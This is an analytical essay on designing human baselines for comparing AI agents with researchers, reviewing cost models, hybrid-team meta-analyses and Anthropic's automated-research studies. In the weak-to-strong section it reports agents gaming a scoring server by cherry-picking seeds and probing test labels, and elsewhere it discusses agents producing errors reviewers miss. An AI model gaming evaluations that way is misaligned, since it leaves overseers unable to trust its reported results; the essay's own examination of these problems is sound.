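|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 50% | $4 | $300 | Model |
| B | $18 | 4% | $450 | $300 | Expert |
| C | $18 | 0% | Unlimited | $300 | Expert |

The hybrid baseline completes all three tasks for $604. Experts alone would charge $900, and the model alone could never finish task C. A new agent lowers the hybrid cost only if it does a task for less than both the expert and the model, so it gets no credit for being cheaper than an expert on task A if it costs more than $4.

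With this approach, the evaluator can update the baseline by running new models, without recruiting anybody again. But it depends on some optimistic assumptions. *Cost-of-Pass* takes an expert's cost per solution to be roughly the cost of their labour, which assumes that the expert succeeds. In METR's time-horizon study, only 62% of the HCAST attempts succeeded. At that rate, an expert's correct solution would cost about $484, and the model would become the cheaper choice for task B.

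The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking whether each solution is correct. On task B, somebody would have to check 25 attempts on average. If each check costs $10, the model's total rises to $700 and the expert is cheaper again. The method also requires a pass mark for open-ended tasks.

A manager has to assign tasks before knowing who will succeed. If the evaluator uses the same results to choose the cheaper side and to calculate the cost, the baseline benefits from hindsight. The evaluator could avoid this by using half the attempts to assign tasks and the other half to estimate costs.

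### What the protocol must fix and record

Whichever design an evaluator chooses, the baseline measures how people perform with a particular tool under particular rules, so another team needs to know both to repeat or interpret it.

| Item | Fix in advance | Record for each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model, scaffold and effort setting | Updates, outages and refusals |
| Permitted uses | Which parts of the work may involve AI | Which parts did |
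| Training | A practice task and a standard to reach | Hours of practice and earlier experience with the tool |
| Spending limit | Money for AI and the number of agents allowed at once | Tokens, cost and unused budget |
| Logs | What the software saves, with participants' consent | Prompts, replies, code changes and working time |
| Compliance | What counts as a breach and what follows from it | Checks carried out and breaches found |

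The model version matters because recruiting experts can take months, and a vendor may update its assistant in the meantime, which would give early and late participants different tools. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this by fixing the Coder's model, its effort setting and the Claude Code version. If the fixed version will become unavailable before the study ends, it is better to finish all attempts on one task before switching than to mix versions within a task.

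The rule "participants may use AI" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether they may ask for ideas, hand over the whole task or submit work they have not read. The evaluator should decide which uses to allow at each stage of the research, including choosing an approach, coding, interpreting results and writing up. The rule should also cover AI summaries in search results, which participants may see without asking for them.

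A spending limit keeps the baseline from turning into a test of the assistant. Without one, a participant could start 20 agents, submit the best result and contribute little else. If an agent run costs $60, a limit of $60 allows one full run or many short requests, and a limit of $1,200 allows all 20 runs. Either limit can be reasonable, but the agent under test should have a comparable budget.

Working time is hard to log when AI does part of the work. Some developers in METR's study worked on something else while an agent was running, and struggled to report how long each task took. An evaluator can ask participants to work on one task at a time, or have the software record when they are reading, typing or waiting. The log should list waiting time separately, since a client might not have to pay for it.

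Compliance checks have to cover both the use of forbidden AI tools and the failure to use the AI provided. Evaluators can check the official assistant's logs to see whether a participant ever opened it, since a "human with AI" who ignored the AI is an unaided participant. They cannot tell from those logs whether an expert in a design like TasteVal's asked another chatbot for ideas. To check this, they can combine screen recordings with a short interview in which participants explain why they chose each experiment. It also helps to promise participants that they will not lose pay for honestly reporting that they broke the rules, and to publish the results with and without those attempts.

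## Interpreting a baseline from humans who use AI

Suppose experts working with an AI assistant score 0.60 on a research task. To learn what each side contributed, an evaluator needs two more scores: what similar experts achieve unaided (H) and what the same AI achieves as an agent without an expert (A). With HA as the hybrid score, there are three differences to calculate:

- what AI adds to the human: HA − H
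- what the human adds to AI: HA − A
- the gain over the better of the two: HA − max(H, A)

Two invented cases differ only in the hybrid score.

| H | A | HA | What AI adds | What the human adds | Gain over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the hybrid scores 0.50, it does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. A manager who compared only staff with and without the assistant would conclude that the assistant was a success, without noticing that the staff lowered its result.

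The hybrid score alone isn't enough to calculate any of these differences. A score of 0.60 is also possible if H is 0.70 and A is 0.30, which would mean the assistant made the experts worse. Comparing an agent with a hybrid baseline shows what the human adds only if the agent and the assistant are the same model, with the same scaffold and comparable budgets. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a test of office work, let 20 experts use agents and found that they beat agents working alone. It calls this result a "human baseline" and infers a gap between agents and "actual human capabilities". That doesn't follow, because a hybrid can beat an agent even when the unaided human scores well below the agent, as in the first row of the table.

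On one task, the hybrid's gain over the better side is always the smaller of its gains over people alone and over the AI alone. With several tasks, the gain depends on whether the evaluator picks the better side once, by average score, or separately for each task. Suppose people score 0.8 and 0.2 on two tasks, the AI scores 0.4 and 0.8, and the hybrid scores 0.7 on both. The hybrid's average of 0.7 beats the AI's 0.6 and the people's 0.5. But giving each task to the side that does it better would average 0.8, if somebody knew in advance which side that was.

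### Do hybrids beat both of their parts?

A hybrid could always match the better of the person and the AI if the person knew when to ignore the AI's work and when to submit it unchanged, but people often misjudge this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, covers only generative AI. Both report differences in standard deviations.

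| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 include AI alone |
| Hybrid minus humans alone (95% interval) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Hybrid minus the better of the two (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, AI helped people, but people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. It is reassuring that the two analyses agree, since they share almost no studies. However, AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 9% of the update's results include AI alone, so most of this research can measure how much AI helps people but not whether adding people improves on AI alone.

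Part of the 0.23 loss may be a statistical artefact, because picking the better of two noisy averages tends to overstate how good that side is. If the two sides were equally able and each average were as precise as one from 50 participants, the bias would be about 0.08 standard deviations, which probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

In the 2024 analysis, hybrids did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human when the human was better alone, and 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the hybrid 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the hybrid 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing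 when to trust it.

If this pattern holds for research, people will start to lower agents' results once agents overtake them. But about 85% of the pooled results came from choices between fixed options, whereas much of research involves producing something new. On tasks that required producing something new, hybrids scored 0.19 higher than the better of the human or the AI alone, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. In almost all the experiments, the AI also only gave advice and a human made the final decision. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they do in TasteVal, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show that dividing the task caused the better results.

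Even when a hybrid beats both the human and the AI alone, the gain can be tiny. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people with the most effective form of AI help answered 38.3% of 122 low-confidence questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for AI alone, a difference of less than one question.

### METR's 2025 trial of developers

People can ignore an unhelpful assistant only if they notice that it is unhelpful, and the developers in METR's first productivity trial did not notice. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tools dated from February to June 2025 and were mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude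 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% corrects for this. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, so self-reports are a poor substitute for an unaided condition.

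The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. AI use was optional, and they didn't use it on 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings. The trial therefore measures the effect of allowing AI, which is probably what a manager wants to know but may differ from the effect of using it.

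Becker and colleagues rightly caution against extending the result to small or unfamiliar projects, where developers have less of a knowledge advantage over the AI. Their trial compared only aided and unaided work, so it measured how much AI adds to developers' work but not how much developers add to what AI can do alone. In preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution alone, but typically left out tests or documentation. This suggests that the developers were stronger than the AI, a case in which the 2024 meta-analysis would lead one to expect a gain from combining the two. The trial found no such gain, so an average over a hundred experiments evidently can't be relied on to predict the result of another.

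### Three kinds of team checking research

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring all three conditions in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, usually of three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce published social science results from the original data and code, find coding errors, and propose and run two further checks on the findings. Thirty-three teams used no AI, and 35 used ChatGPT freely, with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The other 35 were AI-led, so they could not read the article, code or data and had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance.

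| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | Assisted minus human-only | Assisted minus AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% | −2.5 points | +54.3 points |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | −0.96 | +0.51 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 | +0.40 | +0.71 |
| Teams with two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% | −2.2 points | +22.9 points |

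Of the four differences between AI-assisted and human-only teams, only the one in major errors is statistically significant (p = 0.006). It is also the most worrying, because major errors could change a paper's conclusions. The reproduction rate was unlikely to show a benefit from AI. The organisers had already run the same code with minimal changes, and human-only teams were at most six percentage points below a perfect rate.

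The AI-led teams are a poor proxy for an agent. A modern agent opens files, runs code and reads error messages itself, whereas people on these teams passed material to and from the AI by hand. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as a likely lower bound on what AI could do, so the 54-point gap overstates what people would add to an agent working alone, even in 2024. Incentives were weak in all conditions because participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did.

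### How a hybrid baseline ages

Brodeur and colleagues published their results in June 2026, 18 months after the last event. Their human-only results are probably still a fair guide to what teams can do without AI, but nobody knows how the AI-assisted teams would do with a current model.

A newer agent makes this problem easy to overlook. Suppose the model in the opening example, which scored 0.55 alone and 0.60 with experts, has a successor that scores 0.70 alone. The successor beats the old hybrid by 0.10:

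new agent − old hybrid = (new agent − old agent) − (old hybrid − old agent) = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10

The 0.15 is the progress from the old model to the new one, and the 0.05 is what experts added to the old model's score. The formula doesn't include what experts would add to the new model. They might reach 0.80 with it, adding more than they did before, or 0.65, lowering its score.

In AppSci-Bench, the 14 human attempts, all with access to Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 0.58. Claude Opus 5 alone scored 0.59 in Anthropic's scaffold, on the stricter lowest-of-three-builds measure. It is fair to say that Opus 5 did about as well as applied scientists with access to Opus 4.8. But the participants did not have access to Opus 5, so the results cannot show whether applied scientists still improve on the best available model.

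A baseline can go out of date within months. Developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI, but the ten who returned for the follow-up took 18% less time with it. If their unaided speed had not changed, their time with AI would have fallen by 31%, from 119% to 82% of their unaided time. This estimate is rough because the follow-up had selection problems and six of the original developers did not return.

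A report can reduce misinterpretation by naming the assistant wherever it mentions the baseline, as in "experts with Opus 4.8". It should also include the old assistant's score without the experts, because readers otherwise cannot separate progress between models from what the experts added.

### When both sides use the same model

If participants use the same model as the agent, both may make the same mistakes. Suppose the model gets 30 of 100 details wrong and unaided experts get 20 wrong. Experts who accept all of the model's work also get 30 wrong, so the agent appears to match them, although they would have done better unaided. If they correct half of the model's mistakes and add none of their own, they get 15 wrong. A tie between an agent and a hybrid baseline can therefore mean either that the agent is as good as the experts or that the experts copied the model's work.

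In AppSci-Bench, people and the agent tended to do well on the same tasks. This may be mostly because some tasks are harder for everyone, but both sides also relied on Opus 4.8, which evaluates its own work poorly. In 13 builds where it tried to improve its program using tests it had written, its scores on those tests rose by 16.9 points on average, while its benchmark scores rose by 3.2. A participant who asked Opus 4.8 to write tests could easily have become overconfident too. To find out how much the shared model matters, an evaluator could give half of the participants an assistant from another company.

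### Who accounts for the cost

The differences also depend on what each condition costs. Suppose the agent scores 0.55 for $60, and the hybrid scores 0.60 with $60 of AI use and eight hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. The expert's time makes up 95% of the hybrid's $1,260 cost because expertise is expensive, so that percentage doesn't measure how much of the work the expert did.

At these prices, the expert raises the score by 0.05 for $1,200. But the hybrid's total budget of $1,260 would also buy 21 agent runs. If the best of those runs scored 0.62 when rescored, the hybrid would score 0.02 lower at the same cost, even though it beats a single run. Evaluators should therefore report the hybrid's score relative to both a single agent run and an agent given the hybrid's whole budget.

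An agent that often fails can still save money if people do the tasks it fails. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 to reproduce an economics study. If AI succeeds on 37% of studies and people do the rest from scratch, an automated first attempt saves money if it costs less than 0.37 × $365, or about $135. This assumes people can easily tell when the AI has failed, which is more plausible when the task is to match a published number than when it is to find errors. The trial doesn't show what an automated attempt would cost, because its AI-led teams still used three researchers each and took longer than the other teams.

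### Which baseline is the right one?

Supporters of unaided baselines want a measure that doesn't change as AI improves. If an unaided expert needs eight hours for a task, that figure stays the same, so evaluators can compare agents from different years. Experts who use AI finish faster as assistants improve. The same task might take an expert two hours with AI, so an agent that completes it would appear to have a two-hour time horizon instead of an eight-hour one. If assistants sped people up as fast as agents improved, the measured horizon would never grow.

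The objection to unaided baselines is that few researchers still work without AI, and those willing to do so may be unusual. One developer told METR that working without AI felt like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People may also lose skills they no longer practise, so an unaided baseline can change over time. But evaluators can keep using the unaided results they already have, and need new ones only for new tasks. This works until the old tasks appear in models' training data or models solve nearly all of them. Evaluators then need new tasks, and must again find people to do them without AI.

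The argument for hybrid baselines is that an employer today chooses between an agent alone and an expert who uses AI. If the agent scores 0.55, an unaided expert 0.40 and the two together 0.60, the agent beats the expert by 0.15, but removing the expert from the pair still lowers the score by 0.05. Comparing the agent only with the unaided expert would wrongly suggest that the expert's labour had no value. Chan and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may better reflect how companies will use AI in research.

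Critics can object that a hybrid baseline compares AI partly with itself. Running the assistant alone largely answers this, because it shows how much of the hybrid score the AI could have reached without people. Critics can also object that the baseline's meaning changes with every new assistant. This is harder to answer, but the value of labour does change when tools change, so a measure of it should change too. The evaluator then has to repeat the measurement, which is expensive.

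Each side is right about a different claim. Measuring a long-run trend in what agents can do requires a baseline from people working without AI. A claim that agents could already replace researchers requires a hybrid baseline, because it depends on what researchers add to the AI's work. When the law or a safety rule requires a human to make the decision, the useful comparison is between people working with and without AI.

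### Measuring all three conditions

Chan and colleagues and METR have proposed ways to test people, AI and hybrids on the same tasks. Chan and colleagues' three-team comparison would set rules in advance for how people and AI interact, and these rules affect what a gap between the scores means. A win for the hybrid team shows that human oversight improves the results if people mainly review the AI's work, but not if the two sides work in parallel without interacting.

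METR's note on the expenditure horizon instead sketches a hypothetical curve of hybrid performance against spending. METR expects this curve to lie above both the human and the agent curves if people use AI efficiently. In the earlier example with two invented curves, splitting the work achieved a 1% gain for $1,875 instead of $2,500. But splitting the work efficiently requires knowing when to stop paying for the agent, and METR cites the 2025 developer trial as evidence that hybrids can do worse than people alone.

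METR's curve covers every budget but contains no data. The three-team comparison would produce data, but the proposal does not say how to match budgets. An evaluator can combine them as follows:

1. Choose 12 tasks from the kind of work the claim is about, and fix the assistant's model, scaffold and rules of use.
2. Recruit 12 experts who agree to work with or without AI. Each attempts four different tasks, two in each condition, and learns the condition only after accepting the task. This gives two aided and two unaided attempts per task.
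3. Run the same model alone six times on each task, in the same scaffold, with nobody steering it.
4. Record scores at several levels of total spending, with the same prices for labour, tokens and computing in every condition.
5. Have graders who do not know the condition score the final work. Keep people who quit, or who ignore the AI, in their assigned condition.

The 48 human attempts would cost $57,600 at $1,200 of labour per attempt, or about $438,000 at TasteVal's average cost per expert run.

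Even this design can detect only large differences. If single attempts at a task vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.09 for what AI adds and 0.07 for what the human adds. The design would probably detect a true difference of 0.20, but it could not distinguish one of 0.05 from noise. Detecting 0.05 with 80% probability would take about 190 tasks, even if the difference were the same on every task. A study of 12 tasks that finds no human contribution does not show that experts are unnecessary, and its report should state how large a contribution it could have missed.

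Chan and colleagues point out that a large lead for mixed teams could undermine a company's marketing of its agents. A company that runs such a study should therefore commit, before it sees the results, to publishing them, or let an outside group run the study. When a new model comes out, the evaluator can immediately run it alone on all 12 tasks, then pay new experts to use it on four tasks drawn at random. Those eight attempts would give only a rough estimate of what people add, with a standard error of about 0.12, but they would show whether the old hybrid score is badly out of date.

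## Checking published claims that agents match or beat researchers

A headline that agents have beaten researchers usually leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. Six questions, a short version of the reporting checklist given earlier, bring out what is missing:

1. Who were the humans?
2. What did they have to work with?
3. Which budgets did the evaluator match?
4. How did the evaluator summarise the attempts on each side?
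5. Could the humans use AI?
6. Which claim follows: feasibility, difficulty, a match with experts under stated limits, or the replacement of research labour?

The three cases below all come from Anthropic.

### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) reported that two researchers recovered 23% of a performance gap in seven days, and that nine agents then recovered 97% in five. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. In the main dataset, the model has to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

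The score is scaled so that 0 is the weak teacher's performance and 1 is the performance of the same strong model trained on correct labels. The top of the scale is a model's result, so 97% does not mean 97% of what a person could achieve.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies the two humans as co-authors. They spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, could invent new methods and had the humans' code to start from. The 23% is therefore the score of a reference solution, the best of four published methods after tuning. Nobody knows what the two humans would have scored if they had spent the week on new ideas.

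"Seven days" and "five days" are also misleading measures of effort. The nine agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing. Wen and colleagues do not report how many hours the humans worked, how much computing they used, or whether they used AI. If both humans worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, that time would cost $16,800, so the two sides may have cost about the same, before counting the humans' computing.

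The agents' score is the best of many attempts. They could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, and Wen and colleagues concede that this turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such hacks. Selecting the best score probably explains only a small part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.23, but it does inflate the agents' 0.97.

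The researchers also helped the agents by starting each one with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without those directions, a second team of nine agents reached almost three times the human score (somewhat less than 69%). There was only one team in each condition, so some of the difference could be luck, but the 97% is partly the result of human choices about which directions to explore.

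How well the result transferred depended on the method and the dataset. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset, the latter about twice the human-tuned score for coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Under the researchers' rules, they could retune settings for the new datasets but could not change the methods.

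A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems gave a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method tested had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the result is weak evidence about the one that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a strong enough signal out of the production model, and they tried only one simple way to get it.

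Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents "outperform human researchers" and that automating this kind of research is already practical. The evidence that it is practical is much better than the evidence that agents outperform researchers. For $18,000, agents made a large gain on a problem with a clear score, and part of the gain carried over to new data. To show that agents outperform researchers, the study would need to compare them with people who had the same brief, starting code and access to scores. Anthropic warns that the result does not mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

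### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited people from outside the project for *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying prompts designed to get round safety training. A method's score is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that it closes, combined over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. Methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities are disqualified.

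The 28 researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and none had less than a year. Each had also written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They chose the failure they felt most confident about, which probably helped them, and their 30 ideas cover seven of the ten. They earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI to search for papers and write up an idea, but the concept had to be their own.

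The biggest difference between the researchers and the agents was feedback. The researchers described a training method on a web form, and the study team then implemented it and trained the model three times with different random seeds. The researchers could not run experiments or revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, training and scoring one method after another and sharing what they learned. A typical team tried about 150 methods.

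Anthropic's example is deception, on which the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The agents' figure is for their best method, averaged over several runs, while the human figure is the average of six ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea. The agents reached 82% in the main run, so the best human idea must have closed about 68%. Comparing the best result from each side reduces the agents' lead from 65 points to about 14.

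Chen and colleagues say this should not be treated as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not iterate and the highest of about 150 noisy scores overstates how good the winning method is. They present the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

Matching the budgets would not have fixed the comparison, because the agents saw about 150 scores before settling on a method, while the humans saw none. If anything, the agents were at a financial disadvantage against the six human ideas. Model calls cost about $4 per agent-hour, so a full run of five agents for 48 hours costs $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each adds about $190 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The total is about the cost of eight hours of one researcher's time.

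The study's timings suggest how much this mattered. On four failures, at least one human idea passed the ability check and scored above zero. The agents took between 2.8 and 14.5 hours to beat the best such idea on each failure, and 8.6 hours on average. Their first proposals must therefore have scored lower, so the humans would have won on all four if only first ideas had counted. However, this compares the best of several human ideas with whatever the agents tried first.

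The scoring rule also puts people who cannot see their results at a disadvantage. The score is a geometric mean, so an idea that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but falls just below the starting level on a third scores zero. An agent would see the drop and adjust the method. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and the only human idea for power seeking failed the ability check.

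On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method share the same core idea, which is to train the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gives without pressure. The human author called the proposed settings "starting values to tune", and an agent could have spent the next day tuning them. Much of the agents' lead here may therefore come from refinement, which is real research work, but the researchers had no chance to do it.

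It is also unclear whether the agents' lead over the researchers would hold on a different test, because the comparison used the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. Chen and colleagues put four of the agents' deception methods through a simulated conversation audit, where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Four methods are too few to be sure, but if moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top doesn't improve the audit score, beating a good human idea on the leaderboard may not either. Running the human ideas through the same audit would be an easy way to check.

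Agents ended with similar scores in the 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal and the 30 that did not. In hybrid-baseline terms, the human contribution was close to zero, but only for the choice of starting direction. In all the runs, the agents read the same survey of published research and worked on benchmarks that people had chosen.

The choice of what to measure greatly affects the result, so an evaluator who credits the whole result to the agents overlooks the people who made that choice. In one experiment, three teams of agents each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but each team's winning method barely changed the average score on three other benchmarks.

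In a second comparison with human work from the same report, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic describes the agent's recipe, which uses about 2,400 training examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Chen and colleagues note that the agent was optimising directly for this audit, whereas the production procedure has to cover far more than ten failures.

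The study supports the claim that agents with many scored attempts can, at low cost, beat the untested ideas of experienced researchers. A fairer test would let a few researchers see their scores and revise their methods over several rounds. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers, because people at leading AI companies may have stronger incentives, more resources and more time.

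### Scores that take a person 8 or 40 hours

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often replace a human baseline with a threshold. According to METR, the card for Claude Opus 5 does this for a series of AI research tasks. Each task has a score that a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours, and the model passes if it beats that score. Anthropic lists six tasks of this kind in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, including writing fast GPU programs, forecasting time series and training a language model.

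Passing the threshold does not show that an agent matches experts in general, because readers cannot tell from the threshold alone who the person was, whether they used AI, or how many attempts the agent had.

When a model far exceeds a task's passing threshold, multiplying the time a person needs to reach that threshold doesn't reliably show how much human work the model's result represents. On a task about speeding up the code that trains a language model, Anthropic estimates that a person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. That is 13 times the fourfold speedup, but it doesn't follow that the model did 13 times as much work, or 52 to 104 human hours.

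The conversion fails because it uses only one point on the human curve. The human-equivalent effort of the model's result is the time people would need to reach 52-fold, and nothing about the first fourfold speed-up fixes that time. Going from the original speed to four times that speed takes two doublings, and going to 52 times takes about 5.7. Suppose the first doubling takes a person d hours and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then:

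hours = d · (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

If r is 1, the time is d · n. All the assumptions in the table are consistent with the estimate of four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up.

| Assumption about further work | Human time for a 52-fold speed-up |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes as long as the last | 11 to 23 hours |
| Each takes twice as long as the last | 68 to 136 hours |
| Each takes three times as long as the last | About 260 to 520 hours |
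| People run out of improvements before 52-fold | Undefined |

The answer could be two working days or several months. People might achieve the later doublings quickly, if one good idea removes several bottlenecks at once, or they might never achieve them. Even one more measurement would help. For example, if an expert had reached a 16-fold speed-up only after 40 hours, that would rule out the first row, which implies at most 16 hours.

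A given speed-up also represents different amounts of expert work on different tasks. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic associates a 300-fold speed-up on the task of writing fast GPU programs with about 40 hours of expert work. That speed-up is 75 times the training-code threshold, but it corresponds to only 5 to 10 times as many hours. The model reached a 427-fold speed-up in one experimental scaffold, and again nobody can say how long a person would take to match it.

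Once models pass the highest thresholds, the tasks no longer distinguish between them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated and that the company now relies on its general impressions. Failing a threshold can still rule out a capability, but passing every threshold leaves the larger question open. Extending the human curve to 80 or 160 hours would restore some of the information but would be expensive.

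### Research without a score to climb

The agents in all three cases had a number to improve. Pass rates have been low on difficult debugging tasks, which developers also use to test models. These results are consistent, because someone speeding up a program can measure the effect of each change and keep whatever helps, whereas someone fixing a hard bug may see no sign of progress until they find its cause.

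A low pass rate, however, needs the same checks as a high speed-up. If the bugs once held up a company's own engineers for days, an outside expert given the same files and the same few hours as the agent might also fix very few of them.

Agents also seem weaker at judging research than at improving a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals is better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement between researchers is 77%. On a scale where guessing (50%) is 0 and human agreement is 1, the model scores 0.37. But the benchmark favours people, because its answer key consists of human opinions and includes only those that researchers held strongly. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

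The clear rejections in the shadow evaluations are consistent with OpenAI's modest success rates on longer tasks. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that lower scores are not the only problem, because when people have to judge the work, training pushes agents towards the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. A human baseline with the same reviewers would not fix this, because an agent could beat the baseline by making errors that are harder to see. The graders would need an independent way to find errors, such as faults planted in advance.

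Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI systems could become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. A 52-fold speed-up is strong evidence of narrow capabilities.

Anthropic's assessments of its models are far more cautious than its headline results. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it rated that model well below its researchers and engineers and cited external testing by METR as consistent with this. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it called the new model "far from substituting" for them.

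The same model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much GPU time as the best experts in TasteVal. Both findings can be true, because designing experiments for a well-defined problem is only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic adds that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with Kwa's higher estimate for a researcher's output, because progress may speed up by less than output does. Anthropic is judging its own models against its own thresholds, so these statements deserve the same scrutiny as its claims of success. They do show, however, that the company does not treat its agents' wins as evidence that they could replace its staff.

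### The answers side by side

In the table, "not disclosed" marks details missing from a study's report, and "not shown" marks what can't be determined from a threshold in hours alone.

| Question | Nine agents and two researchers | Twenty-eight researchers | System-card thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who were the humans? | Two of the study's authors | 28 safety researchers with relevant papers | A person who reached the score; skill and number not shown |
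| What did they have to work with? | Four published methods to tune; access to scores not disclosed | The rules and benchmark names; no experiments or scores | Not shown |
| Which budgets did the evaluator match? | None; 800 agent-hours against seven days for two people, whose hours and computing are not disclosed | None; up to 48 hours for five agents against up to 8 hours per idea; average human time not disclosed | Human time is fixed; the agent's budget is not shown |
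| How did the evaluator summarise the attempts? | Best tuned method against the agents' best submission | Average or best human idea against the best of about 150 methods | One human score against the agent's score; number of agent attempts not shown |
| Could the humans use AI? | Not disclosed | Yes, for finding papers and writing up, but not for the concept | Not shown |
| Which claim follows? | Agents can improve greatly on four tuned methods; no match with experts shown | Agents with feedback can beat experts' untested ideas; no match under equal conditions shown | The agent passed a score of known rough difficulty; no conversion into hours beyond it |
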